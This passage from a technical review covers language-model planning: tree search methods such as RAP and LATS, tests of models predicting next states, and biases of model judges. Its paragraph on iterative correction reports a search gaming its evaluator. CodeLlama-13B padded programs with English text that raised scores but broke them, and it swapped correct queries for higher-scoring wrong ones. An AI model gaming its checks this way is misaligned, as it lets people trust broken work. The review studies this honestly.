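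A comparison within LLaMA-33B is more informative. Sampling ten complete chains solved only 7% of the four-step problems, even counting a problem as solved if any of the ten was correct, while ten iterations of RAP returned a correct plan for 86%. The budgets are still unequal, because each iteration takes several model calls. But sampling more chains looks like a poor alternative here, since going from one chain to ten raised the success rate by only five percentage points.

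The method also helped a larger model, Llama 2 70B, on a full set of 602 problems with up to twelve steps. When the worked examples in the prompt were a random mix of lengths, a single chain of thought solved 5% of the problems and RAP with 10 iterations solved 51%. RAP's success rate fell from 74% on six-step problems to 17% on ten-step problems and 9% on twelve-step problems. RAP solved 65% overall when the examples were the same length as the test problem, but choosing such examples requires knowing the length of the solution in advance.

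### Mathematics and logic

The gains were smaller on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. LLaMA-33B solved 29.4% of the problems with one chain of thought and 46.8% by majority vote over ten chains. RAP solved 48.6% with ten iterations, and 51.6% when it combined the answers from all ten iterations.

An iteration takes more model calls than a chain, however. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models*, reran majority voting and RAP on 400 GSM8K questions and counted the model calls. With Llama 3 8B, majority voting scored 84.5% with 10 calls, and RAP scored 82.5% with about 128. RAP was 4.5 points behind with Llama 2 13B and practically level with Mistral 7B. Chance could explain most of these differences, but RAP showed no clear improvement with any of the three models, despite using more than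 ten times as many calls.

Part of the waste occurs because the tree treats two wordings of the same sub-question as different branches. Lee and colleagues grouped such duplicates and ran the tree search only when the initial chains disagreed. This raised accuracy with Llama 3 8B to 86.0% and cut calls to about 42.

On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems that ask whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules, Hao and colleagues scored both the true-or-false answer and the proof. RAP got 94.2% of answers right, compared with 89.8% for a vote over 20 chains of thought. It gave a correct proof in 78.8% of cases, compared with 64.8% for a single chain of thought. The gain in proofs is more interesting because a model can guess a true-or-false answer, and voting cannot easily combine proofs.

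### What the code supplied

RAP's general method has the agent sample actions, but in Blocksworld the program listed every legal move in the current state, and the model only had to assign each one a probability. Hao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to RAP keeping track of the state and so avoiding illegal moves. The model predicted that state, but code applied the rules that determined which moves were legal. The chain-of-thought baselines had no such filter, and one illegal move was enough to make a plan fail.

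A program that can list the legal moves already contains much of what it would need to compute their results exactly. For example, it would take little more code to record that picking up a block leaves the hand full. A six-step problem also has at most $5^6$, or 15,625, sequences of moves, and an ordinary program could try them all almost instantly. Nobody needs a language model to solve Blocksworld, but it is useful here because a model's predictions are easy to check.

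The goal count came from code too. Hao and colleagues tested the rewards separately and in combination:

| Rewards used in Blocksworld | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.14 |
| Goal count | 0.21 |
| Action likelihood | 0.46 |
| Action likelihood and goal count | 0.88 |
| All three | 0.91 |

The paper does not specify which problems it used, but every figure matches a whole number of problems solved out of the 57 four-step problems, and 0.88 is also the main result for that group. If the test used those problems, adding self-evaluation to the other two rewards solved two more of them, which could easily be luck.

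Without a reward, the search solved about one problem, even though it still had its tree, legal moves and predicted states. It needed an evaluator to make use of them. The model's most useful contribution to evaluation was its estimate of which move tends to come next in a plan, which scored 0.46 on its own, compared with 0.14 for its explicit judgment of whether a move was right. Hao and colleagues suggest that judging a move in this puzzle is difficult because it takes several steps of reasoning, a problem that later tests of self-critique examine directly.

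The jump from 0.46 to 0.88 probably has two causes. The goal count guides the search toward states closer to the goal, and its large bonus marks a finished plan as the one to return. Without that bonus, the program may have found correct plans and then chosen others. The count is far from a perfect guide. In one example that Hao and colleagues describe, the plan meets one of two goal conditions right away and thereby blocks the other. RAP also made this mistake in its first iterations, but tried a different order in later ones. The count correctly identifies a finished plan only if the predicted state is correct.

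On the math problems, self-evaluation had more effect, at least in short searches. On the first 300 GSM8K questions, adding it to state confidence raised accuracy from 35.0% to 41.0% with one iteration, but only from 44.7% to 45.0% with ten. Action likelihood was less useful than in Blocksworld and lowered the ten-iteration result to 42.3%. Most of these differences could be due to chance. Still, likelihood is plausibly a better signal for short moves in a fixed format than for sentences, whose likelihood also depends on word choice.

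This makes it hard to say how much the world model itself contributed. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Reasoners*, compared three methods on Llama 2 70B and limited each search to ten reasoning chains. In Blocksworld, chain of thought solved 5%, tree of thoughts at most 9%, and RAP 51%. They credit the explicit world model for the difference. But RAP also had the goal count in its reward, and tree of thoughts did not, so the two methods differed in more than the world model. The two differences are connected, because code can count the goal conditions met only if it has a description of the state to check. Predicting states may therefore have helped mainly by making an exact goal count possible.

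Results on the other tasks fit this explanation. In the Game of 24, where RAP had no reward of this kind, it solved 7% of the problems, the same as depth-first tree of thoughts. On PrOntoQA it scored 59%, about the same as chain of thought at 58%. In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo solved 45% of the Blocksworld problems with a single chain of thought, close to what Llama 2 70B achieved with search.

Separate predictions can also introduce errors. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether Kublai Khan or his grandfather practiced monogamy. RAP answered 77% correctly, but only 28% of its reasoning chains passed a step-by-step check by GPT-4, compared with 34% for chain of thought. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the question-and-answer format, which encourages the model to fill in unnecessary details. In the Kublai Khan example, the model stated that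 he had a harem of 7,000 women, which GPT-4 marked as false, although the final answer was right.

### Real observations in place of predictions

If predicted states are unreliable, a program can carry out each action and use the real result instead. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) introduces LATS, a search that works this way. LATS extends ReAct, which prompts a model to alternate written thoughts with actions, such as web searches, and gives it the real result of each action. Instead of following one sequence of actions as ReAct does, LATS explores many with Monte Carlo tree search. Each state in the tree consists of the task, the actions so far and the observations the environment returned, so the method needs no world model.

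The language model still proposes and evaluates. It scores each new state only after seeing the observation, and the program combines this score with a measure of agreement:

$$V(s) = \lambda \, LM(s) + (1-\lambda)\, SC(s)$$

Here $LM(s)$ is the model's score, and $SC(s)$ is higher for actions that the model proposed more often from the same state. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the task. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the program includes it in later prompts.

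Programming shows the benefit most clearly. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, GPT-3.5 solved 63.1% with RAP and 83.8% with LATS, which ran each candidate program and fed the results back to the model. With GPT-4, LATS reached 92.7%, slightly above the 91.0% for Reflexion, a simpler method that retries after written self-criticism. LATS uses real execution results instead of predicted states, but it still lacks a sound verifier, because the model wrote the tests used in the search and a wrong program could pass them.

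The results are less clear on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. The environment told the agent whether a submitted answer was correct, which an agent helping a real user would not be told. Over 100 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 32% with ReAct, 42% with the best of 250 ReAct attempts, and 63% with LATS. But a version of LATS that used only the model's own knowledge, without access to Wikipedia, scored 62%. Observations from Wikipedia therefore made almost no difference by themselves, although using both versions in turn raised the score to 71%.

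LATS still depended on the evaluator. Without the model's score, its result fell from 63% to 37%, even though the environment still reported when an answer was correct. Replacing Monte Carlo tree search with depth-first search lowered the result to 42%, while removing the written accounts of failure lowered it only to 58%.

Using a real environment also changes how backtracking works. In RAP, a bad move happens only in text, so the program can abandon it and lose only some computation. LATS must carry out a move to learn what follows, so it needs a way to return the environment to an earlier state. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this requirement as a limitation but argue that many tasks meet it. A program can rerun code from scratch, and an agent on a shopping site can go back to the search page. In WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products, LATS raised the share of fully correct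 purchases from 28% with ReAct to 38% over 50 tasks. An agent spending real money could not try 30 purchases and keep the best. A world model is most valuable when actions are costly or irreversible, but wrong predictions also do the most harm in those cases.

*GATS* (2026) takes a third approach, in which the search uses a world model separate from the language model. The search calls the language model for a prediction only when it meets an unknown action, and stores the result for reuse. GATS solved all 100 synthetic planning tasks without calling the language model during the search, while LATS solved 92% with about 37 calls per task. But tasks that a planner can solve without a language model are weak evidence about how GATS would perform on problems whose rules nobody has written down, where a language model's predictions would be needed.

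## Component tests: predicting the next state

RAP's results in Blocksworld suggest that predicted states can be good enough to plan with, but the puzzle has very few rules, and Hao and colleagues scored the finished plans rather than the predicted states. A direct test gives the model a state and an action, then compares its prediction with the actual next state.

### GPT-4 as a simulator of text games

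Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, using 31 small text games from the ByteSized32 collection, in which players do things like mix paint or run a bath. They recorded 76,369 transitions and tested GPT-4 on a sample of 2,954. In the main conditions, each prompt contained the game's rules, one or two worked examples from another game, the action, and a list of every object with its properties.

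When the action changed something, GPT-4 predicted the new state correctly at most 59.9% of the time. It got up to 77.1% of the action's direct changes right, but at most 49.7% of the changes that the game made by itself. For example, when a player turns on a sink with a cup in it, the direct change is that the sink is on, and the game then fills the cup. GPT-4's errors were concentrated in properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature.

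Four of the researchers also tried the task on five games that were especially hard for GPT-4. They averaged 80% and GPT-4 about 50%, but they had picked the sample so that GPT-4 would fail about half of it.

### What happens over ten steps

Wang, Todd and colleagues also estimated how errors would add up. If each prediction is right with probability $p$, a sequence of $n$ predictions is right throughout with probability $p^n$, and

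$$0.599^{10} \approx 0.006,$$

which is under 1%. They did not measure this, because GPT-4 received the true state before every prediction. The estimate assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the simulation never recovers from one.

Neither assumption has to hold. If GPT-4 always predicts some kinds of action correctly and always fails on others, a sequence made up of the easy kinds will succeed every time. Errors can also disappear. If the model forgets that the cup fills, and the player then empties it, the predicted cup and the real one match again. Suppose a wrong state becomes right with probability $r$ at each step. The accuracy $a_n$ then follows

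$$a_{n+1} = p\,a_n + r(1-a_n),$$

and settles at $r/(1-p+r)$. With $p=0.599$ and an arbitrary $r=0.2$, that is about 33%, not zero.

The estimate is also very sensitive to $p$. At 99% accuracy per step, ten steps all succeed 90% of the time, and a hundred steps 37% of the time. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites single-step accuracy of about 99% for models trained on highly structured environments, such as simulated household tasks.

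Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, measured the decline directly. In one of their environments, a simulated company called CEO-Bench, a trained model that used each predicted state as the input for the next scored 92.2 out of 100 after one step and 72.2 after ten. Compounding the one-step score over ten steps ($0.922^{10}$) would give about 44, though the comparison is loose because the scoring gives partial credit. A program that repeated the last known figures scored 59.2 after ten steps.

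They then inserted a false fact, a loss of \$5,000 a week, into the starting state. This lowered the same model's score by 8 points after one step and 12 after ten, so the damage lasted but grew only slightly. An irrelevant false fact had almost no effect. Another model wrote the changes from all ten actions in a single call, and code applied them to the state. It scored 81.7 after ten steps, and the false fact lowered its score by only 1.7 points on average. Some of its advantage over the step-by-step model came from additional training; with equal training, its average lead was 3.1 points.

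### When a wrong prediction is harmless

A search program can make the right choice without an exact prediction, as long as its candidates stay in the right order. Suppose action A is really worth $v_A$ and action B is worth less, $v_B$, and prediction errors shift their scores by $e_A$ and $e_B$. The program still picks A if

$$e_B - e_A < v_A - v_B.$$

An error that shifts both scores equally cancels out, and a small error matters only when the candidates are close.

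For example, a player wants a cup of water, and an empty cup is standing in the sink. The evaluator gives 1 point for a full cup, 0.5 for holding an empty one and 0 otherwise. The program compares turning on the sink with picking up the cup.

| Predicted result of turning on the sink | Score | Score for picking up the cup | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup fills with water at 15 °C (correct) | 1 | 0.5 | Turn on the sink |
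| Cup fills with water at 40 °C | 1 | 0.5 | Turn on the sink |
| Sink is on, cup stays empty | 0 | 0.5 | Pick up the cup |

An exact-match test counts the last two predictions as equally wrong, but only the missing water reverses the choice. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes the same problem in WebShop, a simulated store. A predicted page can nearly match the real one but omit the product the user wants. A prediction that includes the product leads to the right action even if its wording differs from the real page.

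Looking only a short way ahead also limits how far prediction errors build up. At 59.9% accuracy per step, the chance of an entirely correct prediction is 36% over two steps and 21% over three. A program can instead predict one step, carry out the best action, observe the real result and start again from there, which engineers call *model predictive control*. Each observation replaces the predicted state, so errors don't carry over to the next step. But the evaluator then has to identify promising states without any prediction of what follows them.

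### Web agents that imagine the next page

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, which applies this method to websites. At each step, GPT-4o proposes several actions, such as clicking a link, and drops those that seem irrelevant. It then describes how the page would change after each remaining action, and rates the predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program averages several ratings per action and carries out the action with the highest average.

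Gu and colleagues compared this with a reactive agent, which acts without looking ahead, and with a tree search that actually visits the pages. They could run the tree search only on VisualWebArena, a set of self-hosted test sites, because the search, like LATS, must be able to return the environment to an earlier state.

| Method with GPT-4o | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
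|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Tree search on the site | 26.2% | – | – |

On VisualWebArena, these figures correspond to about 41, 55 and 61 completed tasks, so imagined pages gave most of the benefit of real ones. WebDreamer was also much faster than tree search. A shopping task took the reactive agent 88 seconds on average, WebDreamer 179 and tree search 786. The gain on Mind2Web-Live is only five tasks and could easily be luck.

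WebDreamer also gives clearer evidence about prediction than RAP does. When Gu and colleagues removed the imagined pages and had the model rate the proposed actions directly, the agent scored only slightly above the reactive agent and well below the full system. The quality of the predictions matters too. With the small open model Qwen2-VL-7B as its world model, WebDreamer did no better than the reactive agent on two of the three test sets. After training on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, the same model came close to GPT-4o on all three.

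Looking two or three steps ahead worked less well than looking one step ahead, but better than acting without lookahead. The model tended to propose convenient actions that the predicted page did not offer, so every path looked fairly promising and the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones.

### Training a model to predict

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, applied reinforcement learning to prediction. They started from a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and first trained it to imitate answers by the much larger DeepSeek R1, which is called *supervised tuning*. They then had it make a group of predictions for each transition in the ByteSized32 data, and rewarded prediction $i$ with $R_i=1$ if it matched the true result exactly and 0 if not. Training strengthens or weakens each prediction according to its *advantage*,

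$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

If two of eight predictions are right, each right one gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. The original model predicted almost no changed states correctly, so supervised tuning had to come first.

| Model | State unchanged | State changed |
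|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B model | 12.0% | 0.1% |
| After supervised tuning | 38.9% | 24.2% |
| After reinforcement learning, exact-match reward | 73.6% | 33.1% |
| After reinforcement learning, reward tailored to the task | 83.7% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% |

(GPT-4's 51.6% comes from a version of the test in which it listed only the changes; the 59.9% comes from writing out the whole state.)

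Most of the improvement was in recognising when an action does nothing, which helps a search discard useless actions. But a search must also choose between actions that do have an effect. It needs correct predictions of the changed states for that, and the model still got two thirds of those wrong.

Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict changes to web pages and used it in an agent similar to WebDreamer. Reinforcement learning raised the model's F1 score from 49.9% to 65.1%. This score combines the share of predicted changes that were real with the share of real changes that the model predicted. The agent's success rate rose only from 12.1% to 14.3%. Better predictions can't help when none of the proposed actions is good or when the evaluator misjudges the result.

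### Writing the simulator as code

A language model can also write the simulator as a program, which then predicts each next state. In the sink example, the program would contain a rule that any cup in a running sink fills with water. Code applies the rule the same way every time and does arithmetic exactly, which removes one of GPT-4's main sources of error. Simulating a step also no longer requires a model call, so a search can run far more steps with the same compute.

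If a model writes a simulator as code and leaves out a rule, the simulator makes the same error on every branch of the search. Replaying recorded transitions can expose the gap, and one correction fixes it everywhere. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a 2025 system called Code World Models, which turns a game's written rules into Python and runs Monte Carlo tree search on the result. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of the games tested.

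Code that looks complete can still fail. *Agent2World* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 mini on writing whole games from the ByteSized32 collection. With several standard prompting methods, the programs contained over 90% of the required objects and actions, yet only 6% to 14% of the games could be won. A program may have a sink, a cup and a command to turn on the tap, but lack the rule that makes the water fill the cup.

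This approach suits environments with fixed rules that someone can write down, such as board games and many software tools. It is much less useful for predicting what an unfamiliar website will show or how a customer will reply.

A model can also write the rules in ordinary language, as Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) showed in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*. Their agent, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, started without any rules, revised a rulebook as it played, and used the rulebook to predict one step ahead. After reinforcement learning, it won up to 54% of Minesweeper games, compared with 26% for an untrained agent that had the true rules. Training may account for much of that gap, but the success rate of a version trained without a rulebook stayed low.

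### Measurements from 2026

The broadest recent test is *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,632 prediction tasks about code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. It gave 20 models the history of an interaction and a final action, and compared their predictions with the result of running that action. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1%. All 20 models failed on 631 of the tasks.

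On average, models got 43.5% of items right when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only the objects named in the action, and 5.1% when it also changed other objects. This resembles GPT-4's difficulty with indirect effects, but almost all the items in the last group are also very long and require the model to reconstruct hidden information. In one of them, a formula depends on a value that changes 49 times over 720 turns and never appears in the text. Astra worked out the correct value, 89, while Grok got 262 but did the rest of the calculation correctly.

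These tasks are much harder than the ones on which GPT-4 scored 59.9%, so the scores don't show that models have become worse. In RAP, the prompt states the current position in full, while in GlobeBench the model often has to work it out. A long answer also fails if a single value is wrong, and refusals count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.4% overall but refused 675 items, so it solved about 45% of those it answered. Each item tests only one transition, so GlobeBench does not measure how errors build up.

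It doesn't test whether predictions help an agent choose, either. Wang, Gao and colleagues came closer by continuing the same company's history in three ways, including aggressive growth and cost cutting. They checked whether each prediction was closer to the outcome of its own plan than to the outcomes of the others, and compared the results with a forecast that ignored the plan. Only their fully trained model passed. Two trained models that predicted directly from the history did worse than the forecast, even though their average accuracy was respectable. A search using such a model would have little basis for choosing between plans. The researchers didn't test any of the models in a planning system.

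Predictions may also be least reliable for the candidates that are most important to reject during search. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict the results of machine-learning experiments. It includes failed runs in the training data because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on programs with bugs.

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) compared agents with and without a world model. Of the existing methods, the one that best predicted observations lowered the agent's score in all four comparisons, for example from 49.3 to 41.8. The paper's new method raised the score in three of them, by 1.5 to 7.8 points, and lowered it in the fourth.

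## Component tests: judging candidates

Even a search that predicts every next state correctly will fail if its evaluator ranks the wrong state first. Researchers test a language model as an evaluator by giving it candidates of known quality and comparing its judgments with the correct ones. For questions without a correct answer, they compare its judgments with human preferences.

### How a program gets a judgment

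The fastest method is the one RAP used for self-evaluation, which scores a candidate by the probability of "Yes" when the program asks whether it is correct. This takes one forward pass and rarely produces ties, but the model can't write out any checks before it answers. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, used this method with OpenAI's models, which gave them only the five most likely tokens. When "Yes" was missing from the five, they used one minus the probability of "No". (This is a different team from the one that tested tree of thoughts with open models.)

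A program can also ask the model for a *numeric score*, such as a whole number from 1 to 5, and let it write its reasoning first. With so few possible scores, ties are common. If the model gives three of ten answers the top score and two of those three are correct, picking one of the three at random has a two-in-three chance of choosing a correct answer.

In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two candidates and names the better one. The judge doesn't need a consistent scale, but its verdict doesn't show whether either candidate is good. Depth-first search prunes candidates below a fixed score, so it cannot run on comparisons alone.

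A *tournament* turns comparisons into a ranking. In a round robin, the judge compares every pair and each win earns a point, which takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, or 45 for ten candidates. A knockout needs only nine, but one mistake can eliminate the right candidate. If one of eight candidates is correct and the judge picks it with probability $q$ each time, it survives the three rounds with probability $q^3$. That is about 45% for $q=0.765$ and 90% for $q=0.964$, if the errors are independent. (Both values of $q$ are measured accuracies that appear below.)

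Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested ten judges inside such procedures. For each problem, a model produced ten answers, one of them by always taking the most likely next token. They measured a judge's helpfulness as

$$h=\frac{p_{\text{judge}}-p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}}-p_{\text{greedy}}},$$

where $p_{\text{greedy}}$ is the success rate of that one answer, $p_{\text{oracle}}$ is the rate with perfect selection, and $p_{\text{judge}}$ is the rate with the judge selecting. The best judge reached 0.177, so it captured less than a fifth of the possible gain. Four of the ten had negative scores, which means that their selections were worse than simply using the greedy answer.

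An 8-billion-parameter judge scored 0.039 and its 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.177, although the two were only about four points apart on RewardBench, a standard test of judges. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because the answers in each pair come from different models, so a judge can often pick the right one by its style. In a search, the candidates usually come from one model and look alike, so a high score on a standard test may overstate how useful a judge is there. However, none of the ten judges was a reasoning model.

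### Position, length and self-preference

*Position bias* is a tendency to favor the answer in a particular place. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured it for 21 judges in March and April 2026. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. The share of first-position choices differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but by 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B.

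In a search, the effect of position bias depends on how the scaffold orders the candidates. If it always lists the current best first and the new candidate second, a bias toward the first position favors early candidates, and the search stops improving. If it keeps the proposer's order, the first suggestion gets an advantage unrelated to its quality.

Repeating the question doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges, yet it gave almost identical verdicts when asked again, with a reliability of 0.992. Asking in both orders does reveal the bias, but deciding what to do when the two verdicts disagree is harder. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping positions lowered the accuracy of three models by 6.5 to 11.1 points on a set of deliberately misleading pairs.

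Harder questions tend to make the problem worse, and people mostly use search on hard questions. Norman and colleagues found that swapping the order changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and 17% on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 13% to 38%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the strongest judges, changed fewer verdicts on the harder set.

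The evidence on *length bias* is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length, at most about 0.01 for any of the 21 judges. But in *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared twelve judges with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and ten of the judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. On overall quality, this gap was close to zero when the answers had similar lengths and 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other.

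People chose the longer answer in about 60% of those comparisons. If they also prefer longer answers on MT-Bench, a judge that agrees with them should show some correlation with length, so a correlation near zero may mean that the measure misses the effect. The preferred length also differs between models. In *Judging the Judges*, three judges, including Gemini Pro and a Llama model, preferred answers expanded with filler, while Claude preferred the shorter versions.

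Deeper states contain more text, so a judge with length bias pushes the search toward deeper lines regardless of their quality. In best-of-n, the same bias makes the program return padded answers. In repeated revision, it rewards every round that adds text.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers or those of related models. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve pairs of a judge and a related model and found a preference of 5 to 11 points in nine. GPT-5 favored answers from an old version of GPT-4 by 11 points, but Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavored its own.

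Some of this apparent self-preference may just be uncertainty. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and compared how often it voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's wrong answer put in its place. On average, the second rate accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time on a reading test, but for other models' wrong answers even more often. Some larger models still preferred their own answers after this correction. Most of the judges dated from 2024.

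When one model proposes every candidate, a uniform preference for its own writing raises all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. The preference matters when candidates come from several models, or when a score has to pass a fixed threshold, because the program then accepts wrong answers too easily. The uncertainty that Roytburg and colleagues found is a bigger problem for a scaffold that uses one model in both roles, because the evaluator is least reliable on the questions the proposer gets wrong, which are where the search depends on it most.

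Adding more judges does not reliably improve the verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their five best judges scored 0.46 with each other but only 0.28 with people, and a majority vote among them did no better than the best single judge. A convincing explanation does not guarantee a correct verdict either. In 87% of the cases where a judge disagreed with the human verdict, readers could tell from its explanation which answer it had chosen, so the explanation usually supported the wrong verdict.

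### How accurate an evaluator has to be

When Yao and colleagues swapped GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in tree of thoughts, the weaker model hurt performance less as evaluator than as proposer. Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner test by varying only the evaluator. Their proposer was CodeLlama-13B, a small open model for writing programs. Two of their problem sets, Spider (400 questions) and Bird (300), required queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The third contained 500 math word problems from GSM8K, which the model had to solve by writing a Python program.

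They compared three ways of using the evaluator's scores:

1. *Re-ranking* samples five complete programs and returns the one with the highest score, so it is best-of-n with n = 5.
2. *Iterative correction* has the proposer revise the best program for up to ten rounds. It stops early if the score exceeds 0.99 or fails to improve for three rounds.
3. *Tree search* builds the program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. It takes the partial program with the highest score, generates possible next steps, has the proposer complete each one, and gives each step the highest score among its completions. It returns the first complete program to enter its list of scored candidates.

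In the first experiment, the evaluator was an oracle with adjustable accuracy. Code compared each program's result with the true result and computed a score $s$ between 0 and 1. It returned $s$ with probability $\tau$ and $1-s$ otherwise.

For a math problem, a correct program has $s=1$ and a wrong one has $s=0$. The correct program therefore scores higher with probability $\tau^2$, the two tie with probability $2\tau(1-\tau)$, and the wrong one scores higher with probability $(1-\tau)^2$. If a coin flip decides ties, the correct program wins with probability

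$$\tau^2+\tau(1-\tau)=\tau.$$

At $\tau=0.9$, it wins outright 81% of the time, ties 18% and loses 1%.

Re-ranking improved steadily as $\tau$ increased. Tree search did worse than the other two methods up to $\tau = 0.8$, then improved sharply and began to beat both at 0.9. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the oracle was perfect.

One likely reason is that tree search gives each step the highest score among its completions, so a single false approval is enough to promote a bad step. Suppose a dead-end step has five wrong completions. The chance that at least one gets a top score is 67% at $\tau=0.8$ ($1-0.8^5$) and 41% at $\tau=0.9$. Re-ranking selects only once, from finished programs, so an early mistake can't lead it into a bad branch.

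Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods, mainly because it repeatedly completed partial programs to score them. Even with a perfect oracle, tree search solved 76.2% of the Spider questions and re-ranking solved 71.0%. On Bird the figures were 29.3% and 27.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues then measured real judges on pairs of one correct and one wrong program. GPT-4-Turbo, the best of them, gave the correct program the higher score in 76.5% of pairs on Spider, 76.2% on Bird and 93.8% on GSM8K. For CodeLlama-13B, the figures were 58.2%, 49.4% and 62.2%, which is no better than chance on Bird.

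In half of the 50 misjudged Bird pairs examined, CodeLlama-13B had preferred a query that would not run. The scaffold was therefore changed to run every program, reject those that failed and show the judge the results of the others. This raised CodeLlama-13B's accuracy on Bird from 49.4% to 79.6%, and GPT-3.5's on Spider from 67.0% to 90.0%.

The final experiment put real judges into the full procedures. The table shows a selection of the results:

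| Problems | Evaluator | Pairwise accuracy | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | CodeLlama-13B | 62.2% | 39.7% | 10.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 72.1% | 47.0% | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 with run results | 76.5% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| GSM8K | Perfect oracle | – | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| Spider | GPT-3.5 with run results | 90.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
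| Spider | Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B with run results | 88.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Spider | Perfect oracle | – | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

GSM8K could have been the most informative case, because GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge there was above the level at which tree search began to win in the simulation. But Chen and colleagues left GPT-4-Turbo out of the full runs because of its cost, and the best judge they did run on GSM8K was 76.5% accurate. Tree search scored a few points higher than re-ranking there, but they ran it on only 100 of the 500 problems, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods. The study leaves open whether tree search helps on GSM8K when the judge is over 90% accurate.

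The Spider results come closer to answering this. GPT-3.5 reached 90.0% accuracy as a judge when it was shown the results of running each query, yet tree search solved slightly fewer questions than re-ranking. The 90% threshold is probably too low for real judges, because it came from an oracle whose errors were random. A language model that wrongly approves a certain mistake will probably approve it every time, and a longer search gives that mistake more chances to appear.

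The 10.2% for iterative correction is an example of a search exploiting a flaw in its evaluator. When prompted to correct its Python, CodeLlama-13B often copied the old program and added explanations in ordinary English. The explanations overlapped with the wording of the problem, which raised the evaluator's score, but the result would no longer run. On Spider, with the fine-tuned judge, re-ranking solved 37 questions that iterative correction did not. In 15 of them, iterative correction had found the right query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

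### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could improve its answers by criticizing them. GPT-4 proposed a solution, then checked it in response to a separate prompt. If GPT-4 approved the solution, the program stopped. Otherwise, GPT-4 tried again with all earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds.

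The test problems came from four sets, with 100 from each. The Game of 24 problems were the ones Yao and colleagues had used. In graph coloring, the model had to color the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a color. The other two sets were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules as Blocksworld but disguises the names of the actions and objects.

For comparison, a sound verifier replaced GPT-4's checks. In one version it reported only that an answer was wrong, and in another it also named the first error. A third, simpler version resent the original prompt, without any history, until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

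| Method with GPT-4 | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier, right or wrong only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier, names first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Same prompt, up to 15 attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
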